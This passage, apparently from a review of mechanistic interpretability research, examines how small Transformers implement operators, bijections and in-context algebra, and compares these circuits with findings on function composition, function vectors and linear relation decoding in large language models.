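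Agarwal and colleagues propose that attention in the first layer sets up a separate direction for each possible symbol, the middle layers concentrate attention on the symbols still possible, and the last layers refine the probabilities. In their ablations, removing any layer increased the error more than tenfold, and removing one first-layer head, which they call the "hypothesis-frame head", did far more damage than removing any other head. They attribute most of the numerical calculation to the MLPs and routing to attention, because linear probes for the entropy improved mostly after the MLPs.

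The evidence for separate directions is weak. The keys in the first layer had an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the expected value for such random vectors is √(2/(192π)) ≈ 0.058, so the trained keys are only slightly closer to orthogonal than random vectors. The ablations also do not show that the network eliminates symbols one by one. A more specific test would be to edit the activations so that one unused output looks used, then check whether its probability falls to zero and the others rise equally.

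### A circuit that follows a definition

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced a complete circuit for functions defined in the prompt. (The preprint is titled *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*.) These functions rearrange and repeat their arguments, so they are not always bijections, although swapping two arguments is a position permutation.

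A prompt might contain the question A S B, the colours A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and the definition B S D = pink blue pink. By this definition, S gives the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is blue red blue. The next prompt may give S a different definition and A a different colour.

The network is a Transformer whose encoder and decoder each have two layers of eight heads. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. Tang and colleagues describe its method in three steps. The function symbol counts as a position, so the two arguments are in the first and third positions.

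| Step | What attention does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unbind | gives each colour in the definition the position of its symbol there | pink blue pink becomes third, first, third |
| Rebind | gives each colour the position of its symbol in the question | red is first, blue is third |
| Produce | reads the next position from the definition and copies the colour that has this position in the question | blue, then red, then blue |

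Unbinding uses two heads. From the first "pink" in the definition, one attends to D and the other to S. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network compares the two positions to determine that D is the argument after S, regardless of where the definition appears in the prompt.

Rebinding also takes two heads, one after the other. The first copies each symbol's position in the question to its other occurrences, so every B is marked "third in the question". The second copies this mark to the symbol's colour, so blue is also marked "third".

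In the decoder, a scanner head moves through the right-hand side of the definition. It starts by attending to the first "pink", where it picks up "third". An output head uses this as its query, finds the colour marked "third in the question", and copies that colour, blue, to the output. The decoder then repeats this for the next colour.

No step requires a stored description of S. Linear probes could not identify the function better than chance anywhere in the network, which Tang and colleagues take as evidence that no single vector represents it. The information is still present, but spread over the tokens of the definition as a list of positions, so a probe that reads one token at a time could easily miss it.

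To test the circuit, they swapped the positions of A and B in the input to the first rebinding head and left the scanning side unchanged. This swap should mark red "third" and blue "first", so the output head should attend to the wrong colour. The head's attention shifted as predicted, while randomly shuffling the positions had no such effect.

Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, whereas nearly every answer with two different arguments should have been wrong after a complete exchange. The scores of the predicted wrong colours rose and those of the correct colours fell, again unlike in the random control. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to other heads with similar roles, which fits their finding that removing any single head does little harm. The circuit would therefore fail the completeness criterion. The study also covered only the attention heads, not the MLPs.

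With two arguments and two to five output colours, there are only 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 possible patterns, and training must have covered nearly all of them. The test prompts were therefore new combinations of symbols, colours and patterns rather than new patterns. A second network was trained on functions with up to five arguments and 16 output colours, which allow far too many patterns to memorize. It reached 96.0%, and all the important heads reappeared, with two merged into one.

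Tang and colleagues call the circuit brittle. When they wrote the function symbol first, as in S A B, accuracy dropped to chance, because the network always treats the second token as the function. The task also never requires the network to apply one function to the result of another.

### Symbols that change meaning in every sequence

The rotation circuit for modular addition stores each number as a set of angles in its embedding. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, made this impossible by changing what the symbols mean from one sequence to the next. Each sequence consists of up to 200 facts such as "pq=s", which state products of elements in one or more groups. In one sequence p might stand for 1 and in the next for 3, so the model can infer its meaning only from the other facts in the sequence.

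A four-layer Transformer was trained on addition modulo 3 to 10 and on the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon, with 16 symbols for all the elements. It was nearly perfect even when neither the answer nor the reversed product (qp for pq) appeared in the sequence.

Multiplying on the left by a fixed element p is also a bijection, since different elements give different products. So p acts as an operator, and the facts that begin with p are examples of it. The same holds for multiplication on the right. Suppose a sequence about addition modulo 4 uses the symbols p, q, r and s, contains pp = r, rq = p and sq = q, and asks for pq. The first fact excludes r, because p cannot give r with both p and q. The other two exclude p and q, because two different elements multiplied by q on the right cannot give the same result, which leaves s. This applies the elimination of Agarwal and colleagues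 to a row and a column of the multiplication table at once.

Todd and colleagues call this closure-based cancellation, and they also identified two simpler methods. The first is copying, in which one head in the last layer finds an earlier statement of the same product and copies its answer. Patching this head's output into a prompt without such a statement raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. If the prompt contains only the reversed product, the head copies that product's answer, even in groups where order matters. On sequences about symmetries, it favoured the correct answer in only 32.5% of such cases, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

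The second method finds the group's identity element. If s is the identity, the answer to ps is p. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the one that earlier facts show to be the identity. Todd and colleagues triggered the first of these steps by moving the last layer's activations in a single direction. The network then answered with one of the two symbols in the question in 99.2% of 5,000 cases where neither was correct. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand symbol look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand symbol in 96.1% of cases. When the false fact made the right-hand symbol look like the identity, the network chose the left-hand symbol in 79.6% of cases.

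For cancellation, the researchers looked for a 16-dimensional part of the last layer's attention output that carries the set of possible symbols, and another that carries the excluded ones. Replacing the first part with its counterpart from another sequence produced the predicted answer in 99.8% of cases. This test is less demanding than swapping a part chosen in advance, because they had trained the choice of dimensions to produce these answers. Two attention heads provide independent evidence, since they attend mostly to the answers of facts that share the left or right symbol with the question, and lower the scores of those answers.

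Todd and colleagues also wrote ordinary programs for each method to count how many questions it could answer. They ran the programs in the order shown, on questions that copying cannot solve.

| Method | Questions solved, averaged over sequence lengths | Network's accuracy on questions designed for the method (50 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 28.7% | 99.0% |
| Cancellation | another 39.1% | 97.0% |
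| Associativity | another 16.9% | 60.2% |

Using associativity means chaining facts. If gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z. The network learned this last and least well. The three programs together solve 84.7% of the questions and the network solves 87.3%, but this small gap understates how much is unexplained, because the network often fails when a question needs associativity. If it solves only 60% of those questions, the known methods account for about 78% of all questions, leaving roughly nine percentage points unexplained.

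The network's methods transferred to structures not seen in training. It was nearly as accurate on three new groups with eight elements as on familiar groups of that size. On quasigroups, where every row and column is one-to-one but the placement of brackets can matter, its accuracy was at most 50% on questions whose answers could not be copied from the prompt, but rose to 100% with about 50 facts when cancellation left a single possible answer. On magmas, which are arbitrary multiplication tables, its accuracy was close to zero. The other entries in a magma's table do not determine a missing one, and because answers can repeat, a network that excludes used answers may do worse than one that guesses.

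With enough facts, accuracy was near-perfect on semigroups, which are associative but need not have one-to-one rows. This is harder to explain because cancellation is not valid in a semigroup. The test semigroups may have had many repeated products that were easy to guess, or the network may use methods that Todd and colleagues did not find.

### When a permutation is hard to undo

Every bijection has an inverse, but a given network may be unable to compute it. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the prompt describes a permutation and then gives a string to which it has been applied. The network has to recover the original string. Mathematically this is easy. If the matrix P describes the permutation and Y is the original string, the prompt contains P and PY, and multiplying PY by the transpose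 of P gives Y.

They proved that a GPT-type Transformer of any depth cannot do this for any permutation except the identity, if it has to write the whole string at positions the prompt already occupies. For example, if the original string is a b c and the permuted string is b c a, the description fills positions 1 to 3 and the permuted string fills positions 4 to 6. The recovered string needs three consecutive positions, so its first symbol, a, must be at position 4 or earlier. But the prompt contains a only at position 6, and the causal mask stops information from moving to earlier positions. More layers do not help, since every layer has the same mask. Every permutation other than the identity moves some symbol to a later position, so undoing it requires moving that symbol earlier, which the mask prevents.

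The proof assumes a simplified Transformer with attention but no MLPs. Omitting the MLPs matters little because they cannot move information between positions. The important assumption is where the model writes its answer. Alur and colleagues prove that two layers are enough if the prompt ends with one blank token for each symbol of the string. These blank positions come after the permuted string and can attend to all of it. A language model that writes its answer after the prompt also has such positions, which is why the direct-format networks of Ramesh and colleagues could apply position permutations despite the causal mask.

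Applying a permutation in place, like undoing one, moves some symbol to an earlier position, so the theorem's argument rules out both. The theorem therefore also does not show that undoing a permutation is harder than applying one.

Without the mask, two layers are enough even when the answer must be written at the prompt's own positions. The first layer copies the description of each symbol's original place to that symbol. The second layer finds the symbol that belongs at each position of the answer and copies it there. Alur and colleagues trained two-layer networks on strings of ten items, each a row of ten random zeros and ones. The squared error was 0.00015 without the mask and about 2.5 with it, the same as guessing one half for all ten entries (10 × 0.25).

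The masked network did worse than the theorem requires. If it wrote the answer over the permuted string, it could still recover every item whose original place was the same as or later than its permuted place, an average of 5.5 items for a random permutation of ten. Its complete failure suggests that the answer had to appear at the positions of the description, which come before the string. The published construction without the mask computes the answer there.

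Listing a symbol bijection as input-output pairs avoids the problem in both directions. Because each output comes after its input, attention can first copy the input to the output's position. A later layer can then match either symbol of the pair and retrieve the other.

### Stored tables and rules for reading the prompt

These circuits differ from the select-then-apply circuit in what the weights contain.

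| Network | What identifies the operator | Where the mapping is | What the weights contain | What a new operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | a fixed token | MLP weights, if the proposed circuit is right | the operator's table | further training |
| Agarwal and colleagues | input-output pairs | activations from the pairs | ways to retrieve pairs and exclude used outputs | new pairs |
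| Tang and colleagues | one definition | positions attached to the definition's tokens | a way to match positions | one definition in the same format |
| Todd and colleagues | known products | activations from earlier facts | copying, identity recognition and cancellation | enough products, and a structure that obeys the same rules |

A stored table can hold any operator, however irregular, but it doesn't help the network compute a new one. Procedures for reading a prompt work on new operators immediately, as long as those operators meet the assumptions the network learned in training. The circuit of Tang and colleagues relies on the function symbol coming second, and cancellation relies on rows and columns being one-to-one.

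The roles of attention and the MLP may also differ when the prompt defines the operator. A one-layer network with fixed attention weights needs its MLP to apply two different stored bijections. When the pairs are in the prompt, attention weights can depend on the input symbol, so a head can find the matching pair and copy its output without an MLP. The copying head of Todd and colleagues works much like this. Excluding used outputs is a different operation, and probes by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that MLPs contribute to it.

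In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained Transformers on a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Depending on the conditions, the networks either memorized the training chains or generalized to others, and they used different multilayer subcircuits to do so. Each solution came in two versions, one based on the frequencies of single symbols and the other on the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The bijection task has a similar distinction. The set of outputs already used is enough to make predictions about a new input, but a repeated input requires the input-output pairs.

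None of these studies shows a network reliably composing several operators that it has inferred from examples. Tang and colleagues tested one function at a time, and the network of Todd and colleagues was weakest on associativity, the only one of its methods that requires chaining facts. In a direct test, the prompt would define two random bijections by examples, and the network would have to apply one after the other, with and without writing out the intermediate symbol.

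## Comparing the findings with large language models

A circuit found in a small Transformer can serve as a hypothesis about a large one. To test it, a researcher works out what the large model's activations should contain if it uses the same circuit, and finds a task with the same structure that the large model can already do. The researcher then looks for the predicted intermediate value, changes it, and checks whether the answer changes with it.

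Suppose the task is to compute g(f(x)). If a model applies f and then g, f(x) should appear in its layers before the answer does, and replacing f(x) with f(x′) should change the answer to g(f(x′)). If the model has stored the composition as one table, f(x) need not appear at all. The model must be able to do each step alone, because otherwise a failure can't be attributed to composition. x, f(x) and g(f(x)) must also be different tokens so that the researcher can tell them apart.

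### Solving two steps separately and together

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) carried out all these steps with 18 two-step tasks. They chose functions that a language model could have learned from ordinary text.

| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Film's director, then birth year | Cape Fear | Martin Scorsese | 1942 |
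| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |
| Drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible | responsibl | lbisnopser |

Each prompt contains ten example inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input. It does not name f or g, because naming them might lead the model to compute the steps in turn. The model therefore has to infer the function from the examples, and in the main experiments it answers without writing out the intermediate value.

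The compositionality gap is the share of examples on which a model fails the composition, out of those where it can do both steps separately. Press and colleagues had described it in 2022 for GPT-3 models. For the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

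| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, much like the step-by-step format, but some of the gap remained. The o4-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published the model's details. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current systems.

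Part of the gap may come from difficulty in identifying the function rather than in applying it. Examples of "add 100" show a model exactly what f is, while examples of the composition show only the combined effect. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. Ramesh and colleagues name each operator, which removes this source of error, so their models' failures in the direct format are a purer measure of difficulty with composition.

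### When the intermediate value appears

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for f(x) by applying the logit lens to every layer at every token position of the query. They recorded the reciprocal of f(x)'s rank, which is 1 if f(x) has the highest score and 0.5 if it has the second highest. Their main analysis used the 3-billion-parameter Llama and only examples where it could do every step. They dropped six tasks because the model composed correctly on fewer than ten examples of each. One was word reversal, the closest of the 18 tasks to a position permutation.

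When the model answered the antonym task correctly, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle of the computation, before the Spanish word. On the film task, the director never appeared, although the model gave the correct birth year. Even two arithmetic tasks that differed only in whether the model added 10 or 100 showed different patterns. In most examples, the intermediate value was either clearly present or nearly absent, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for that value.

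The presence of f(x) correlated only weakly with success across tasks (r² = 0.22). Within individual tasks, f(x) often appeared even when the answer was wrong, so some of these failures probably occur at the second step. Khandelwal and Pavlick discuss earlier work by Biran and colleagues, who found that language models resolve the two steps in different layers and proposed correcting failures by "backpatching". This method copies an activation from a later layer to an earlier one, giving the model another chance at the second step. Backpatching fits the problem of repeated storage across layers.

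Neither result from the logit lens is conclusive. The director might be present in a format that the lens cannot decode, though a second decoding method gave broadly similar patterns. In the antonym task, "authentic" might appear only because it is closely associated with "bogus". Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore tested the intermediate value by patching.

They took an activation from a prompt that asks for the German translation of an antonym and inserted it into a prompt that asks for the Spanish one. If the activation carries only the antonym of the German prompt's input, the model should answer with that antonym in Spanish, which neither prompt requests. The score of this answer rose by 0.20, while that of the Spanish prompt's original answer fell by 0.95. The score of the German prompt's own answer rose by 0.24, so the activation also carried either the finished German word or information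 about the target language.

The patch thus removed the old answer more effectively than it produced the predicted one, but the rise in the predicted answer is still causal evidence for the antonym. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. In arithmetic, patching mainly raised the answer from the source prompt, as expected if the activation already contained the finished result.

In 2025, Anthropic found evidence that a model can use both mechanisms on one prompt. Its method, *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of a model with components that are easier to interpret, then graphs how these components influence one another and the answer. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the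 activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered Sacramento. But the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. A model can therefore compute an intermediate value and use a shortcut at the same time, and dividing examples into "compositional" and "direct" can hide this.

### A shortcut that random bijections exclude

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips f(x) when a simple geometric relation connects the input to the answer. For each task, they looked for one fixed vector that, added to the embedding of x, gives the output vector of g(f(x)). This operation, called a translation, is more restrictive than a general linear map because it can't rotate or stretch.

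The better a translation fitted a task, the less often the intermediate value appeared (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. The fit of a general linear map was a somewhat weaker predictor (average r² = 0.53). The correlation rests on only 12 tasks, three of which are antonyms followed by translation into another language. The r² also fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the intermediate value with their second decoding method. They suggest that models compute directly what pretraining has represented well and compose the rest, but they did not test this by changing the training data.

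The operator task largely rules out this shortcut. A translation is a case of the additive scheme, which fails for two different bijections, so with one set of embeddings a network could handle at most one symbol bijection, or one composition of them, in this way. Natural facts often avoid this restriction because different relations have different kinds of answer, so a birth year and the name of a capital are not competing answers.

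If Khandelwal and Pavlick are right about the role of translations, language models may have an easy shortcut that doesn't work for random bijections, so a network trained on random bijections has to find another method. This makes the operator task a cleaner test of composition but a poor guide to how often language models compose.

### Operators as vectors

Function vectors, introduced by Todd, Li and colleagues in 2023, are the closest counterpart in language models to the operator vector in the select-then-apply circuit. According to the summary in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), a small set of attention heads in the middle layers encodes the mapping that the examples in a prompt imply. When a researcher averages the outputs of these heads and inserts the resulting vector into a prompt without examples, the model performs the task.

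This closely resembles patching operator A in place of B. It shows that a compact signal can select a function, but not whether the vector is a label for the function or contains the function itself. B's vector in the hand-built circuit is only a label, yet it would pass the same test.

Adding two operators' vectors gives the same sum in either order, so the sum cannot distinguish the composition "B then A" from "A then B". Addition could still work for taking an antonym and translating into Spanish, where the order makes little difference. In general, a model would need some record of order, such as position codes.

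Researchers have since applied the idea to other tasks. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* looks for function vectors in models that process images and text. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) constructs one for understanding negated sentences and tests it on new sentences without examples. Success on unseen inputs would be evidence that a function is reusable, but evidence of composition also requires success on unseen combinations of functions.

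### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 and asked whether one linear map could replace many layers of a language model. For a relation such as "capital of", they approximated the final vector for the object, o, from an intermediate vector for the subject, s:

o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W is an average of the model's Jacobians for a few example subjects. These Jacobians describe how the output vector responds to small changes in s. The factor β scales the part of the map that depends on the subject. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map leads to the same top answer as the full model.

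A linear map can represent any bijection if the symbols have linearly independent vectors. In the hand-built circuit, for example, a matrix that exchanges the first two coordinates implements B. A nonlinear step is still needed, because each operator has its own matrix and the model has to select the right one. The linear map also does not provide a simple way to compose relations. It takes a vector from a middle layer and produces one in the format of the final layer, so its output is not directly suitable as input to another such map.

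Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that linear relation decoders contain less information about individual relations than one might expect. The decoder matrices for 47 relations in the language model GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Replacing them with a trained set of small connected arrays, with under a million parameters in total, gave correct answers more often.

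To explain this, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked well on relations they did not come from, with some accuracies above 70%. For example, the maps for "country of this capital" and "country of this food" both extract the country associated with something. A map that extracts such a broad property is not the table of one operator. On held-out examples from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer. The compression therefore kept some of the ability to handle new subjects, but far from all of it.

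*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examines why faithfulness varies so much between relations. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. Nearly every subject has its own answer in both relations, so being one-to-one cannot explain the difference.

Rohweder and colleagues measured what the model associates with a subject using only the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for". They used it to build a readout for each type of subject, such as countries or people, and checked how highly the readout ranked the answer to a relation it had never been given. Across 28 relations, this score correlated strongly with faithfulness (ρ = 0.74). They conclude that linear decoding works mainly when the subject's vector already contains the answer.

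This is close to the alternative in which a network first computes many possible results and then selects one. Earlier studies that Rohweder and colleagues cite support a similar picture, in which MLPs add many attributes to a subject's vector, largely regardless of the preceding text, and attention later extracts the requested one. In the select-then-apply circuit, selection comes first, perhaps partly for a practical reason. Famous subjects appear in text often enough that it is useful for a language model to retrieve their attributes in advance, while an operator network would have to compute some twenty results for every symbol and discard all but one.

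The evidence for this order is partly correlational. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each linear map's layer and scale using the same subjects they used for scoring, which may inflate the measured faithfulness. The double intervention described earlier, which overwrites a possible finished result and then changes the operator, could test the order directly in a language model.

### Testing general theories on both kinds of model

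A more ambitious way to connect small and large models is to find a theory that predicts the behaviour of both. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories with experiments on small networks and pretrained language models. They trained four-layer Transformers with a vector width of 256 on a range of tasks, using up to 65,536 examples. They also tested five language models on the tasks, giving each model a description and three solved examples and turning off its written reasoning.

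The task most relevant to composition is k-hop induction. Each hop moves from the current symbol to the symbol that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. In the string 0 3 1 0 2 1, the last symbol is 1. The previous 1 is followed by 0, so the one-hop answer is 0. The previous occurrence of that 0 is followed by 3, so the two-hop answer is 3. The network has to give the final answer without writing out the earlier hops.

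| Number of hops | C-RASP | Five other theories | Small networks trained on the task | Language models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard | easy | succeeded with up to 256 symbols | failed on long inputs |
| 2 | hard | easy | succeeded only with 8 symbols | failed on long inputs |
| 3 | hard | easy | never succeeded | failed on long inputs |

The five theories that predict success are right that suitable weights exist, but they do not cover whether training finds them. C-RASP, a programming language whose programs can only count earlier positions with a given property, correctly predicts failure at two and three hops, but probably for the wrong reason. It rules out attention that depends on the content of tokens, yet the small networks learned one hop, which requires such attention. The seventh theory does not apply to this task.

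A count of correct predictions can overstate how good a theory is. C-RASP's predictions matched the small networks' results on 16 of 19 tasks and the language models' results on 12 of 17, the best score of the seven theories in both cases. But the language models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so predicting failure every time would have scored higher than any of the theories.

Two of the theories, MPC and BAPO, also miss a conjectured limit on what Transformers of fixed depth can do with chains of permutations. They predict that Transformers can easily track permutations of five elements over chains of any length, because little information has to pass between positions. They miss the limit because both allow unlimited computation at each position, which an MLP cannot provide.

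Small and large models also differed in which tasks they could do. Small networks learned to retrieve the symbol at a given place in a list, while the language models failed as the list grew. The language models could tell whether a graph contained a particular edge, but the small networks learned this only when training provided an answer for every edge instead of just the final one. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of language models has to include their training data and methods as well as the architecture, a caution that also applies to results from operator networks.

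### How far the differences in the task matter

In the small Transformers, an operator token always means the same thing, whereas a language model may have to infer the function from a vague request or a few examples. A small-network circuit does not explain how a language model makes that inference. It may still explain how the model then applies the function, because work on function vectors suggests that language models can turn several examples into one internal signal. The comparison would then have to start from that signal rather than the prompt.

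**One-to-one functions.** In the relations that Rohweder and colleagues studied, the average number of subjects per answer ranged from 1 to 189. Linear decoding did better than expected where many subjects shared an answer, partly because there were few answers to choose from. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects. This kind of success is much harder with a bijection, because no two inputs share an output. Whether a finding about bijections applies to large language models depends on whether the mechanism needs the function to be one-to-one. A lookup table works equally well for other functions, but ruling out outputs already assigned to other inputs does not.

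Operator experiments usually draw symbols and chains uniformly at random, while some facts appear in text far more often than others. According to Rohweder and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that linear decoding is more faithful for subjects and objects that often occur together. A model may likewise learn to answer frequent combinations directly and compose only the rare ones. To test this in an operator task, a researcher could make a few chains very common, keep every operator in varied rare chains, and patch the intermediate value in both groups. If frequency creates shortcuts, the patch should change the answers to common chains less often than the answers to rare ones.

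An operator network can devote all its components to one task, whereas a language model has to use many of the same components for other tasks too. A similar circuit in a language model might therefore be spread more widely or have side effects. Mondorf and colleagues found overlapping circuits in a network trained on only ten string operations, so sharing already occurs in small networks. Adding unrelated tasks to the operator data would show whether the circuit survives, although a few more artificial tasks would still be much less varied than text.

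A language model starts a new task with representations it has already learned, whereas an operator network starts from random weights. Pretraining sometimes makes little difference. The pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned failed in the same way as their small ones. In Sahasrabudhe's experiments, however, pretrained weights removed most of the difference between forward and reverse tasks. Similar accuracy would not show that the two kinds of model work the same way, because they could use different circuits. A better comparison would be to teach a pretrained model the same operators with new tokens and repeat the patching tests.

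### What natural text adds: competition for capacity

The remaining difference is how many things the residual stream has to represent. An operator network has 31 tokens (21 operators and ten symbols) and 120 dimensions, so every token can have its own direction. Natural text has more useful features than a language model has dimensions. The model can still represent them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, but the overlaps create unwanted connections.

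In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured these connections. They trained a one-layer Transformer with about 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions. They then calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", which are products of the model's actual matrices. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of a token, position or internal feature on another or on the output. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

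In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict the final E after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. The routes through attention and the MLP also favour wrong endings. The model still predicts E because it is the only continuation that all the routes score fairly high.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of weights other than size. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions become without it. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but a weight's size was a poor guide, so anyone who read the circuit from its largest weights would misunderstand it.

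Even a weight with a real effect can be misleading on its own. One feature that responds to line breaks in code depended on attention to earlier code and on weights that suppressed it on tokens other than line breaks. Its strongest positive inputs seemed to come from token positions, but position information also arrived through attention with nearly the opposite effect, so the two largely cancelled to a constant.

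| Least effective weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, or 17 times as many as the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but this is about 8 million. They think that removing interference alone will not reveal a simpler structure, but that a better choice of features might.

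These results show that even one layer trained on natural text can be much harder to interpret than the hand-built table. They do not show how much of the interference comes from a lack of dimensions. The model was trained on about 98 million tokens, each used once, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. Training models with wider residual streams on the same text would help separate the effect of too few dimensions from that of too little training.

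One response is to make language models more like the small networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most connections set to zero. These models contain circuits simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, but they are extremely expensive to train, and results on using them to explain ordinary models are preliminary. Turner and colleagues also cite Drori, who found that such circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

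Researchers could also add operators to a small network, or narrow its residual stream, until the tokens have to share directions. They would still know the tables exactly, so they could measure how interference affects patching before trying it on a language model. ARC's difficulty with a 432-parameter network is a reason to proceed in small steps.

### Do different networks learn similar circuits?

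The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, studying one network is a reasonable way to learn about others. If every network learns a different solution, a result from a small network is little more than an example of what a Transformer can do.

The best-known evidence for universality is the induction head, the two-layer attention circuit that performs one hop in the induction task. Altabaa and colleagues note that earlier studies found it in pretrained language models of many sizes. Broader patterns also recur across models. The relation between translations and missing intermediate values appeared in all five models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, and the neutral prompt of Rohweder and colleagues predicted linear decoding in all seven of theirs. But these models have similar architectures and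 learned from similar kinds of text, so their agreement is weak evidence about a network trained only on operators.

The group experiments are a reason not to expect close matches with large language models, since the representations varied with the random seed and Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their networks. The size of the initial weights can also determine whether a network learns a rule. Even within one language model, adding 10 before doubling can produce different internal signatures from adding 100 before doubling.

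The evidence favours a limited form of universality. Different networks often learn the same general operations, such as finding an earlier token and copying what followed it, but the components involved and how they combine can differ. On the operator task, a language model is therefore more likely to share the small Transformers' use of attention to retrieve information about a function than their exact sequence of selection and lookup. Matching weights are even less likely. Showing that language models share the sequence would require successful patching tests on several models and on functions where no direct shortcut is available.
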